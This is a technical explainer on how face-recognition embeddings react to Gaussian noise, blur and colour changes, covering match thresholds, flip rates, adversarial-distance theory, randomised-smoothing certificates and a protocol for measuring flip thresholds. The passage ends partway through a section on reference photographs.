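# How face-recognition embeddings respond to Gaussian noise, blur and colour changes, and when the predicted identity flips

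## How a face-recognition system decides identity, and what a flip is

A face-recognition system compares images of faces, either to check that people are who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Phones use it to unlock, border kiosks use it to compare travellers with their passport photos, and police forces use it to search collections of mugshots. In the first attempts, in the 1960s, Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson had an operator mark facial features on a graphics tablet, at about 40 pictures an hour, and a computer calculated 20 distances from the marks, such as the width of the mouth. Current systems still reduce a face to a list of numbers, but a neural network now produces the list, which is called an embedding and often has 512 numbers. The system judges whether two images show the same person by how similar their embeddings are.

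Sensor noise, missed focus and tinted lighting change a photograph's pixels, which changes its embedding. If the embedding moves far enough, the system makes a different decision, and this change is called a flip. How much noise, blur or colour change it takes to cause a flip depends on the model, the photograph and the type of decision.

### From photograph to embedding

Given a snapshot of a woman at a party, the system first runs a face detector, which finds her face and marks five landmarks on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2021) use a detector named RetinaFace for this step in *ArcFace*, the source of a widely copied training method.

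Next, the program aligns the face by finding the rotation, scaling and shift that bring the five landmarks as close as possible to five fixed positions. It applies these to the whole picture, which straightens her head, and crops out the party around her. In a copy of the alignment code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the eyes go to horizontal positions 38.3 and 73.5 in a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, so they end up about 35 pixels apart whatever the size of the original.

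The embedding network then turns the crop into 512 numbers. Deng and colleagues use networks of 50 or 100 layers, which take 8.9 and 15.4 milliseconds per face. None of the 512 numbers need stand for anything as tangible as the length of a nose. What counts is the direction in which the whole list points, if one treats it as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. To compare embeddings a and b, the system computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows:

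cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, 0.5 means that they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 means that they are at a right angle. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change its similarity to other embeddings.

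Two photographs of one person point in similar directions because training forces them to. During training the network keeps a "centre" for each person in the training set, itself an arrow with 512 entries, and measures the angle between each image and all the centres. An ordinary classifier asks only that the right centre be the closest. ArcFace handicaps the right centre by adding a margin m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to its angle before the comparison. The network then adjusts itself to reduce the loss

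L = −log [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle to the right centre, the sum runs over all the wrong centres j, and s is a scale factor of 64. An image 30 degrees from its own centre has a cosine of 0.87, but the loss treats it as 0.52, so the network has reason to go on pulling the image inwards and away from everyone else. ArcFace has close relatives. CosFace subtracts a margin from the cosine (0.35 in the version that Deng and colleagues tuned), and SphereFace multiplies the angle (by 1.35). In their ArcFace run the typical angle between an image and its centre fell from around 90 degrees at the start to around 30 at the end.

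After training, the engineers discard the centres and keep only the network, which can embed photographs of people who were not in the training data. Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widen the angle between two images of the same person. Such a pair starts closer to the rejection threshold, so less noise would probably be enough to make the system reject the match.

### The match threshold and its two errors

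Verification compares two images one-to-one to decide whether they show the same person. Greg Fiumara's *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a phone does this. The phone stores an embedding (a "template") when the owner enrols, computes a new one at each attempt, and unlocks if the similarity exceeds a match threshold. The phone lets strangers in if the threshold is too low and locks the owner out if it is too high.

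Each mistake has its own rate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), a report on the agency's standing trial of commercial and academic software, defines them for a threshold T as follows:

FNMR(T) = share of same-person pairs that score below T

FMR(T) = share of different-person pairs that score T or more

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Suppose a tester has ten same-person pairs with similarities of 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.27, and ten different-person pairs, of which the highest scores 0.43 and the rest score below 0.25. At a threshold of 0.40, the system rejects two same-person pairs and accepts one different-person pair, so the FNMR is 20 percent and the FMR is 10 percent. Raising the threshold to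 0.50 removes the false match, but the system then rejects three same-person pairs. If noise lowers the similarity of the 0.52 pair to 0.47, the decision flips from match to non-match at a threshold of 0.50 but stays a match at 0.40, even though the embedding moved by the same amount in both cases.

Testers usually choose the false match rate they can tolerate, then use the scores of different-person pairs to find the threshold that gives that rate. Fiumara gives one false match in 10,000 attempts as a reasonable setting for a phone. Ten pairs are too few to measure a rate that small, so NIST runs on the order of ten billion different-person comparisons on its visa photographs.

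In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares a new image, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people and ranks them by similarity. NIST (2021) distinguishes two ways of using the ranking. In investigations, the threshold is set to zero, and the system returns its best candidates, however weak, for a person to review. With a threshold above zero, the system returns only candidates that meet it, and may return nobody. Large galleries need stricter thresholds. If each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, independently of the others, a search through 10,000 strangers would produce at least one false match 63 percent of the time. Fiumara warns that real search systems are more complicated than a series of one-to-one comparisons, so the figure is only a guide.

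### Three different flips

People use "changed prediction" to mean at least three different events, which don't always happen together. In the invented example below, the match threshold is 0.40 and the probe shows the woman from the party, who is enrolled in the gallery.

| State of the probe | Similarity to her own gallery image | Similarity to the closest other person | Accepted as her at 0.40? | Nearest identity |
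|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.31 | Yes | Herself |
| Moderate noise | 0.36 | 0.29 | No | Herself |
| Heavy noise | 0.22 | 0.26 | No | Someone else |

Moderate noise flips the verification decision because the similarity of a same-person pair drops below the match threshold, but she is still the best match in the gallery. Another identity becomes the nearest only under heavy noise, when her identity margin (her similarity to herself minus her similarity to the closest other person) falls from 0.07 to −0.04. A system with a threshold would then return no match, since a similarity of 0.26 is too low, but an investigator's candidate list would rank the other person first.

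In real searches, one of the first two events commonly happens without the other. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, the search often ranks the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human has to decide. The nearest identity can also flip before verification fails. If the woman has a twin in the gallery, slight noise might leave her score at 0.55 and the twin's at 0.57. The nearest identity has then flipped, but her own verification still succeeds comfortably. Noise could in principle also raise the score for two different people above the threshold, which is a flip to a false match.

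In the remaining case, the detector finds no face, so there is no embedding to compare. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests 19 recognition models and three commercial services on corrupted images, counts these refusals separately as a rejection rate. If a service refuses half of the images and gets 96 percent of the rest right, its accuracy is 96 percent on the images it accepted but 48 percent on all the images it received. NIST instead gives a low similarity score to every comparison that involves a failed template. A refusal then raises the false non-match rate and lowers the false match rate, and the totals don't distinguish it from a bad embedding.

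Corruption can cause a detection failure only if the experimenter adds it before the face is detected. Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces with a detector named MTCNN, then corrupted the aligned images. The open models in their benchmark therefore never had to find a face in a noisy picture, but the commercial services did, and they returned "No face detected" for some images. Corrupting the original photograph can also shift the landmarks, so that the network receives a crop that is crooked as well as noisy.

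### Noise, colour jitter and blur, and their units

In the formulas that follow, x is a pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Additive Gaussian noise replaces it with

x′ = clip(x + σn, 0, 1)

where n is a fresh random draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and "clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The noise level σ is thus the standard deviation of the noise before clipping. The code library YAMLE contains a typical implementation, adapted from ImageNet-C, a collection of standard corruptions for testing image classifiers. It draws a separate n for each of the three colour channels, which gives the grain its coloured speckle.

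Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many papers give σ on that scale. Multiplying a σ on the 0-to-1 scale by 255 converts it, so the five levels in Kang and colleagues, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, are about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 grey levels. Some programs rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1 before passing them to the network, and a σ of 0.08 on that scale is half as much noise as 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale.

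After clipping, the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian. At σ = 0.08, a mid-grey pixel almost never reaches either limit, but a dark pixel at 0.05 becomes fully black about 27 percent of the time. The dark pixel also gets a little brighter on average, because clipping limits only the downward changes. At σ = 0.38, about 19 percent of mid-grey values reach one limit or the other.

A severity level alone does not specify σ, which can also depend on image size. In YAMLE's code, level 3 of 5 means a σ of 0.08 for images up to 32 pixels wide, 0.12 for images 64 pixels wide, and 0.18 for larger images.

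Colour jitter is a random change of brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. Definitions vary between programs. YAMLE's versions, which apply a fixed strength at each level, are these:

- Brightness: V′ = clip(V + c, 0, 1), where V is the value channel, the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values.
- Contrast: x′ = clip((x − μ)c + μ, 0, 1), where μ is the average of the colour channel over the whole image. A c below 1 flattens the picture towards that average.
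- Saturation: S′ = clip(aS + b, 0, 1), where S is 0 for grey and 1 for the purest colour.

A hue change adds an angle to each pixel's position on the colour circle. Kang and colleagues use contrast factors from 0.4 down to 0.05. At 0.05, a face whose pixels spanned 0.2 to 0.8 keeps a range of only 0.03, about eight grey levels in an ordinary image file, so rounding removes most of the shading. Their saturation factors are 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5 and 20, so the two mildest levels reduce colour and the other three exaggerate it. For hue, they draw a random shift up to a maximum of 0, 7, 14, 21 or 28 on a scale of 180, so the first severity level leaves the image unchanged.

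Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, an operation known as convolution:

x′(i, j) = Σ G(u, v) x(i − u, j − v), with G(u, v) proportional to e^(−(u² + v²) / 2s²)

The sum runs over all offsets u and v, and the weights G add up to 1. The blur width s sets how far the averaging reaches. About 39 percent of the weight lies within s pixels of the centre and 86 percent within 2s. Kang and colleagues use defocus blur, which averages over a disc. A disc of radius R spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian with s = R/2, so their radii of 3 to 10 pixels correspond roughly to blur widths of 1.5 to 5 pixels.

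The effect of a blur of a given width in pixels depends on how many pixels the face spans. NIST reports the distance between the eyes for its collections of photographs, and this distance differs almost threefold between them. The table shows the effect of the same blur, s = 4 pixels, on a typical image of each kind after the face is shrunk to the standard crop, where the eyes are 35 pixels apart. The last column gives the remaining contrast of a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels of the crop, a little under a quarter of the distance between the eyes. Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with period P by e^(−2π²s²/P²).

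| Image type | Distance between the eyes | Blur width in the 112-pixel crop | Contrast left in an 8-pixel pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border crossing | 38 px (mean) | 3.7 px | 1% |
| Visa | 69 px (mean) | 2.0 px | 28% |
| Mugshot | 105 px (median) | 1.3 px | 57% |

So the same setting nearly erases these features from the border photograph but leaves more than half of their contrast in the mugshot. The distance between the eyes also varies among mugshots, from 34 pixels at the 1st percentile to 297 at the 99th. YAMLE's code adjusts blur width only coarsely for image size, using 0.5 to 1.5 pixels for 64-pixel images and 1 to 6 pixels for all larger ones, whether they are 112 or 1,000 pixels across.

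The same problem affects noise, but less severely. If the experimenter adds noise to a large photograph and the alignment step averages neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the face, much of the noise cancels out. Shrinking the face threefold by averaging blocks of nine pixels cuts σ to a third. If the experimenter adds the noise to the finished crop instead, it reaches the network at full strength.

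## What theory predicts about the noise level that flips an identity

If noise is added to the finished 112-by-112 crop, the σ needed to make another person the nearest identity depends on how far ahead the right person is and how quickly that lead changes as the pixels change. A short calculation predicts the flip rate from these two quantities by assuming that the lead changes linearly with the pixels. That assumption is wrong for heavy noise, but for light noise it has held up well in experiments on ordinary image classifiers.

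### The identity margin and the flip rate

Write x for the list of all pixel values in the crop and e(x) for its embedding, scaled to length 1. Let a be the gallery embedding of the right person and b that of the closest other person, both also of length 1. Cosine similarities are then plain dot products, and the identity margin is

h(x) = e(x) · a − e(x) · b

For the clean photograph of the woman from the party, h is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31. The nearest identity flips when h falls below zero.

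What follows is a derivation, not a measurement. It assumes that b stays the closest rival and that h changes in proportion to the pixel changes. Call the margin of the clean photograph m, and let ∇h, the gradient, be the list of rates at which the margin changes with each pixel value. A small change δ to the pixels then gives

h(x + δ) ≈ m + ∇h · δ

For Gaussian noise, δ = σn, where n holds an independent standard normal draw for every pixel value. The product ∇h · n is a weighted sum of these draws, and a weighted sum of independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is g, the length of the gradient. The margin of the noisy photograph is therefore about m + σgZ, where Z is a single standard normal draw, and it is negative whenever Z is below −m/(σg). So

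P(nearest identity flips) ≈ Φ(−m / (σg))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

The ratio m/g is the shortest distance from the photograph to a point where the two people tie, in a space with one coordinate per pixel value. If d is this distance, the flip rate is Φ(−d/σ). A photograph with a wide margin can therefore flip as easily as one with a narrow margin if its gradient is steeper. The formula also works for verification if m is the similarity minus the match threshold (0.22 for the woman at a threshold of 0.40) and g is the length of that similarity's gradient.

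As an example, give the woman's photograph an invented gradient length of 1.55, so that d is 0.31/1.55 = 0.2. At the five noise levels that Kang and colleagues used, the formula gives these rates:

| Noise level σ | d/σ | Noise draws that flip the nearest identity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.50 | 0.6% |
| 0.12 | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| 0.18 | 1.11 | 13% |
| 0.26 | 0.77 | 22% |
| 0.38 | 0.53 | 30% |

If we solve for σ instead, we find that 1 percent of draws flip at σ = 0.086, 10 percent at 0.156 and 25 percent at 0.30. The noise level at which even a single photograph flips therefore depends on the chosen flip rate, and it more than triples between 1 percent and 25 percent. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) includes this rate in its definition of robustness, which is the smallest noise scale at which a random draw changes the label with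 at least a stated probability. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a related quantity, probabilistic robustness, as the probability that a prediction is correct under random perturbations. For a photograph that the system identifies correctly when clean, this equals one minus the flip rate.

The formula also shows why σ alone does not fully describe the noise. Franceschi and colleagues extend their analysis to Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels, whose effect depends on how it aligns with the gradient. For example, grey grain adds the same random value to all three colour channels of a pixel, while coloured speckle draws a separate value for each. By the same derivation, grey grain can spread the margin up to √3 times as widely as speckle of the same σ if the channels' gradients agree, but hardly at all if they cancel.

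### How flip rates get above one half

When the margin is positive, the flip rate predicted by the straight-line model, Φ(−m/(σg)), rises toward 50 percent as the noise gets stronger but never reaches it. This is because every noise draw that lowers the margin has an equally likely opposite draw that raises it by the same amount.

In identification, a large gallery is enough to push the flip rate above this limit, because each rival has a separate margin and any of them may overtake the right person. Suppose the noise is so strong that the original lead no longer matters, and the similarities to the right person and to k rivals all fluctuate independently by the same amount. The right person then comes first in only one of every k + 1 draws on average, so two rivals already give a flip rate of 67 percent. Verification has only one boundary, the match threshold, so noise can flip more than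 half of the draws only if the similarity drifts systematically downwards instead of just scattering around its clean value. Curvature, clipping and normalisation can all cause such a drift. The figures for them below are derived from invented inputs.

Curvature means that the gradient changes as the pixels change. To second order, noise shifts the average margin by σ²/2 times the sum of the margin's second derivatives, one for each pixel value. A 112-by-112 colour crop has 37,632 pixel values, so even tiny second derivatives can add up to a large shift. If they average −0.001, the shift at σ = 0.12 is −0.27. This cancels most of the woman's margin of 0.31 and raises her flip rate from 5 to about 42 percent. At σ = 0.14 the average margin is negative and the flip rate is about 61 percent, compared with 8 percent in the straight-line model.

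Clipping brightens dark pixels, and the effect becomes large in heavy noise. At σ = 0.38, a pixel at 0.05 ends up at 0.18 on average. Over a patch of black hair, the brightening is nearly the same in every draw, so its effect on the margin doesn't cancel out.

Normalisation can make verification fail, but it does not change which identity is nearest. Suppose that noise adds a random component to the raw embedding, before scaling, that is 1.3 times as long as the embedding and roughly at right angles to it. The sum is √(1 + 1.3²) = 1.64 times as long as the original, so scaling it back to length 1 divides every similarity by about 1.64. The woman's 0.62 becomes 0.38, and a system with a match threshold of 0.40 rejects her in more than half of the draws. The closest other person's 0.31 becomes 0.19, so she is still the nearest identity, because dividing all similarities by the same number preserves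 their order. A high rejection rate in verification is therefore weak evidence that the network has started to confuse people with each other.

### Random noise and the worst case

Before clipping, the noise vector on a 112-by-112 colour crop has a length of about σ√37,632, or 194σ. In the straight-line model, only the part along the gradient changes the margin, and its typical size is σ. The rest, which is almost all of the noise, is parallel to the boundary between the two identities.

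An attacker who knows the network can put the whole change into the direction that leads most directly to a different identity. The smallest change that flips a decision, called the worst-case or adversarial perturbation, has length d in the straight-line model. If 1 percent of noise draws flip the nearest identity, then Φ(−d/σ) = 0.01 and d is 2.33σ, about 1/83 of the noise's length. For the woman's photograph, 1 percent of draws flip at σ = 0.086, where the noise has a length of 16.7 and is plainly visible as grain. The worst-case perturbation has a length of 0.2, the same as changing 2,600 of the 37,632 values by one grey level each.

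*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) supports both the formula and the size of the gap. It proves that when the decision boundary is nearly flat, the random noise needed to change a label is longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of about the square root of the number of dimensions. It also covers a mixed case, in which an attacker searches for the best perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace contains 1 percent of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long as the worst case. Noise with a small adversarial component can therefore change a label at a much lower level than purely random noise.

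To test this, Fawzi and colleagues compared the measured and predicted lengths of such perturbations for four image classifiers, using 1,000 samples for each. In subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the two lengths agreed closely, with an average ratio between 1.00 and 1.10. However, they did not test a single random direction, which is the case of pure noise and the case where their proof needs the flattest boundary.

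Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested pure noise directly. Their formula for a linear model, distance = −σΦ⁻¹(error rate), is the one derived above, solved for d. For each test image, they found the σ at which the classifier got 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, then used a gradient-based search to find the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects and animals) and ImageNet (a much larger photo collection), the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. When they added noise with σ = 0.08 to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled it "miniature poodle" in 0.1 percent of draws. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" image is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, a tenth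 of the predicted distance. For a face search, this suggests that the person who turns up most often under noise may not be the one an attacker could reach most easily.

The formula fits worst for networks trained on adversarial examples. In Ford and colleagues' data, the errors of one such CIFAR-10 network were further from the original images than the formula predicts from its error rate in noise. Adversarial training made a similar network for handwritten digits more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise.

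Ford and colleagues also derive a bound that does not require a flat boundary. They use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the median distance from the noisy images to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For faces, a 1 percent flip rate means that at least half of the noisy photographs are within 2.33σ of a flip, whatever the network. Clipping doesn't invalidate the bound, because it never moves two images further apart. The bound does not limit the distance from the clean photograph to a flip.

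A noise test can therefore expose an insecure system but cannot show that a system is secure. If a tester draws noise 1,000 times without a flip, the true flip rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. In the straight-line model, d is then at least 2.75σ, so a perturbation 71 times shorter than the noise could still flip the identity. Even a flip rate of one in a billion would put d at only 6σ. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had already failed to stop attackers. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick noise test would have raised doubts about them early.

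Training against attacks (adversarial training) usually helps with noise as well. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets of digits, objects and other everyday images, and in most cases adversarial training improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for random perturbations did. It also lowered accuracy on clean images more than those methods did. In *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, adversarial training improved robustness the most of the defences tested, but it also made recognition of unaltered images worse.

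### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also be part of a defence. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of a photograph, identifies each copy, and returns the name that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the pixels shorter than a certain radius R can alter the winner of this vote:

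R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability of the most common name, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If there are only two names, R is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again the distance d from the straight-line model. The two distances match because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among all systems that return the leading name with probability p_A, an attacker can flip one with a flat boundary using the shortest perturbation, so the guarantee holds for every other system. The proof holds for any underlying classifier, including a whole face search with its embedding network and gallery.

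If 99 percent of copies with σ = 0.25 return the woman's name and 1 percent return someone else's, the radius is 0.58. That would permit a change of 148 grey levels in a single pixel value, or about three quarters of a grey level in every value of the crop. The system can only estimate p_A by sampling, which limits the radius further. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all returned the same name, Cohen and colleagues' method would certify a radius of only about 3.8σ at 99.9 percent confidence. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds.

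The underlying network also has to recognise very noisy images, so it was trained on them, which lowered its accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67 percent of ImageNet photographs right, and 49 percent right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44 percent right, and 12 percent right with a certified radius of at least 3.

Instead of counting votes, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies and pick the class whose reference embedding is closest to the average. They proved that if every embedding has length 1, changing the pixels by a distance r moves the average by at most r√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80r/σ. The certified radius is therefore

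r = γσ√(π/2) ≈ 1.25γσ

where γ is the distance from the average embedding to the boundary between the two closest classes. (The published formula for γ squares the distance between the two reference embeddings in its denominator, but the proof leads to the unsquared distance.)

When the references are single gallery embeddings of length 1, γ is the identity margin of the average embedding divided by the distance between a and b. This is a derivation from their formula. If the woman's margin stays at 0.31 after averaging and the two gallery embeddings are at right angles, γ is 0.22, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is only 0.07. Since γ cannot exceed 1, this method cannot certify a radius above 1.25σ, so a clear majority in a vote gives a much larger guaranteed radius. Pautov and colleagues tested their method on bird species and two collections of small object images, and *RetrievalGuard* (2022),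 which similarly certifies the nearest neighbour in an image search, used product photographs, so neither test gives a radius for a face.

Verification needs a bound on how far the embedding moves, because the decision depends on a score and a fixed threshold. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) provide such a bound in *Center Smoothing*. Their method embeds many noisy copies of the image and chooses the embedding with the smallest median distance to the rest. With high probability, a limited change to the pixels is then guaranteed to move this central embedding by at most three times the radius of a ball around it. To certify a pixel change of length σ, the ball must hold a little over 84 percent of the noisy embeddings.

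For the woman's photograph, the similarity of 0.62 is an angle of 52 degrees and the threshold of 0.40 is an angle of 66 degrees, so the central embedding may move by a little under 15 degrees. To guarantee that she stays accepted, about 84 percent of her noisy embeddings would have to lie within 5 degrees of the centre, which is a strict requirement for noise strong enough to be useful.

### What a certificate covers

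These certificates apply only to the smoothed system, not to a phone that computes one embedding from one photograph, even if it runs the same network. They also cover only changes whose total length is below the radius, and ordinary image degradation is usually far longer. A slight blur that changes the crop's values by a root mean square of 0.02, or five grey levels, has a length of 0.02 × 194 = 3.9. A uniform brightening by 0.1 has a length of 19, and a hue shift that turns skin slightly green is in the same range. Even Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, which is barely visible, has a length of 1.9, more than three times the radius of 0.58 in the example above. The smoothed system may well return the same identity after all of these changes, but the certificates don't guarantee it.

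Robustness to noise does not carry over to every other kind of change. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it from 85 to 55 percent on images with the most severe loss of contrast.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows for sound recordings that a certificate holds in the space where the noise was added, and that later processing can change the size of a perturbation by orders of magnitude. The equivalent processing step in face recognition is alignment, so a radius computed on the aligned crop applies to changes in the crop and gives little information about changes to the original photograph.

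Certified results exist for faces, but not for changes to pixels. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) used StyleGAN, a network that generates synthetic faces from a list of numbers, and varied that list in the directions that control pose, age, gender, smile and glasses. They set a limit for each direction, such as 0.5 for pose and 0.8 for smile, within which the face arguably still belonged to the same person. Under an attack that searched within these limits, ArcFace correctly identified 84.9 percent of faces among 100,000 identities, and two versions of FaceNet, an older model, identified 76.9 and 71.0 percent. Enlarging the gallery from 5,000 to a million identities lowered accuracy under attack from around 85 to around 70 percent, as one would expect if adding identities makes the margins between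 them smaller.

Pérez and colleagues then applied randomised smoothing to 500 identities, with noise levels between 0.1 and 1 in the units of StyleGAN's list. They plot the certified radii as curves and describe the share of faces certified within the identity-preserving limits as "remarkably low". They conclude that stronger attacks can fool the models, but the certificates don't establish this, because a certified radius is only a lower limit on robustness. It is bound to be small when the underlying network has not learned to handle the added noise, as with the off-the-shelf models used here. The radii also cannot be converted into a σ for pixel noise, because a step towards glasses or a turned head changes the image in a completely different way.

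## How a flip threshold is measured, and how the measurement goes wrong

The straight-line model predicts a flip rate from the distance d between a photograph and the nearest tie, but testers rarely know d for a real network, so they degrade many photographs by increasing amounts and count the decisions that change. The flip threshold is the lowest strength of degradation at which a stated share of images flips. Two laboratories can test the same network with the same noise and still report very different flip thresholds, because the thresholds also depend on what they compare the photographs with, where they add the noise, and how they set the match threshold.

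### The protocol

A full measurement takes eight steps:

1. Choose the decision: verification, the nearest identity in a gallery, or a search that may return nobody.
2. Set the match threshold on clean photographs of different people, at a stated false match rate, and keep it fixed.
3. Choose the reference photographs, preferably other photographs of the same people.
4. Record the decision for every clean photograph. One that already fails is an error of the system, not a flip.
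5. Degrade the photographs at a series of strengths, with the smallest steps near the clean image.
6. If the degradation is random, repeat it with fresh draws.
7. Fit an S-shaped curve to the share of flips and read off the strengths at the chosen shares.
8. Resample the people, recompute the match threshold and the curve each time, and report the spread of the results.

Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) used an early version of this design in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*. They borrowed it from psychophysics, which studies how perception changes as a stimulus gets stronger or weaker. They tested five recognition programs on 1,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a widely used test set. For each program, they first removed everyone it confused with others or failed to match, which left all 1,000 photographs for four of the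 programs. They then applied nine kinds of change, including Gaussian noise, blur, brightness and contrast, at 200 strengths each.

Removing people who are difficult to recognise ensures that the remaining failures come from the degradation, but the curves then describe easy faces. Identities in a general population would probably flip at lower degradation strengths. The type of decision being measured also matters. Webster and colleagues call their result a rank-one match rate, but their formula counts images whose similarity to the right person stays above a match threshold, which is verification rather than rank-one identification.

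As a guide to the range of blur strengths, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that NIST's quality tests use blur widths of 1 to 7 pixels. It treats a width of 4 pixels as roughly as harmful as shrinking the face to 18 by 18 pixels. Such a range only makes sense for faces of similar size.

### From single photographs to a curve

With noise, each photograph has its own flip rate at each σ. Suppose a tenth of the photographs flip in half of the draws and the rest never flip. Then 5 percent of draws flip, but 10 percent of photographs flip at least half the time, so researchers have to state which share they are reporting. With 1,000 people and one draw each, the standard error of the 5 percent is 0.69 percentage points. Ten draws each reduce it to 0.50 and a hundred only to 0.48, so reducing it much further requires more people.

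Gaussian blur has no random part, so each photograph has a single curve of similarity against blur width. The identity flips where that curve crosses the match threshold, which may happen more than once. If the woman's similarity is 0.62, 0.45, 0.39, 0.42 and 0.30 at blur widths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels on a 112-pixel crop, a system with a threshold of 0.40 rejects her at 2 pixels, accepts her at 3 and rejects her again at 4. A tester who searches by halving the range from 0 to 6 pixels would try 3 first, see a match, and miss the rejection at 2 pixels. A sweep in small steps would find both rejections. A colour change of fixed strength behaves like blur in this respect, while colour jitter of random strength behaves like noise.

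Across many photographs, the share of flips usually rises in an S-shape. A common formula for it is

F(σ) = 1 / (1 + (σ₅₀/σ)^k)

where σ₅₀ is the noise level at which half of the decisions flip and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The table uses invented values, σ₅₀ = 0.25 and k = 3.

| Share of decisions that flip | Flip threshold σ | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.054 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.094 | 24 |
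| 50% | 0.25 | 64 |

All three thresholds come from the same network and photographs, yet the last is 4.6 times the first. The 1 percent threshold also depends on the type of curve fitted. A cumulative normal curve in log σ that agrees with this one at 5 and 50 percent reaches 1 percent at 0.062 instead of 0.054. A tester therefore needs enough data near 1 percent to find that threshold, and can't rely on a curve fitted mostly to stronger noise.

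### How many people the test needs

A person who is hard to recognise in one photograph is often hard to recognise in others, so 20 photographs each of 50 people are not 1,000 independent tests. Resampling whole people, with all their photographs and noise draws, accounts for this, but it fails when flips are rare. If no predicted identity flips in the sample, none flips in any resample, and the confidence interval for the flip rate runs from 0 to 0.

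The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, avoids this problem. For zero flips among n people with one photograph each, its upper 95 percent limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84). That is 7.1 percent for 50 people and 1.3 percent for 300. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes at least 381 people with no flips.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) recommends a Wilson interval adjusted for comparisons that share a person. The paper tests this interval and several alternatives on samples of 50 people from MORPH, a collection of mugshots. At a false rejection rate of 10 percent, the intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, but at 1 percent all of them, including the recommended one, missed it too often. Fifty people are therefore too few for a trustworthy 1 percent flip threshold with any of these intervals.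 The paper covers only verification, not one-to-many search.

The match threshold is itself an estimate, and at strict settings it depends on very few pairs of similar-looking strangers. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, calculate that a test needs at least 448 people to expect ten false matches at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 4,473 people at 1 in a million, even if every pair of people counts as independent. IJB-C, a popular benchmark with 3,531 people, nominally contains 15.6 million different-person comparisons, but at a rate of 1 in a million they carry only as much information as 2.7 million independent ones, which would produce about three false matches. Dai and colleagues therefore recompute the match threshold in every resample. A tester who treats the match threshold as exact will report too narrow an interval for the flip threshold.

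### The same photograph or another one

The easiest reference to use is the clean version of the degraded photograph. Webster and colleagues compared their degraded images with the clean set they were made from. With this reference, similarity starts at 1, whereas at a border kiosk the passport photo and the new image already differ before anyone adds noise.

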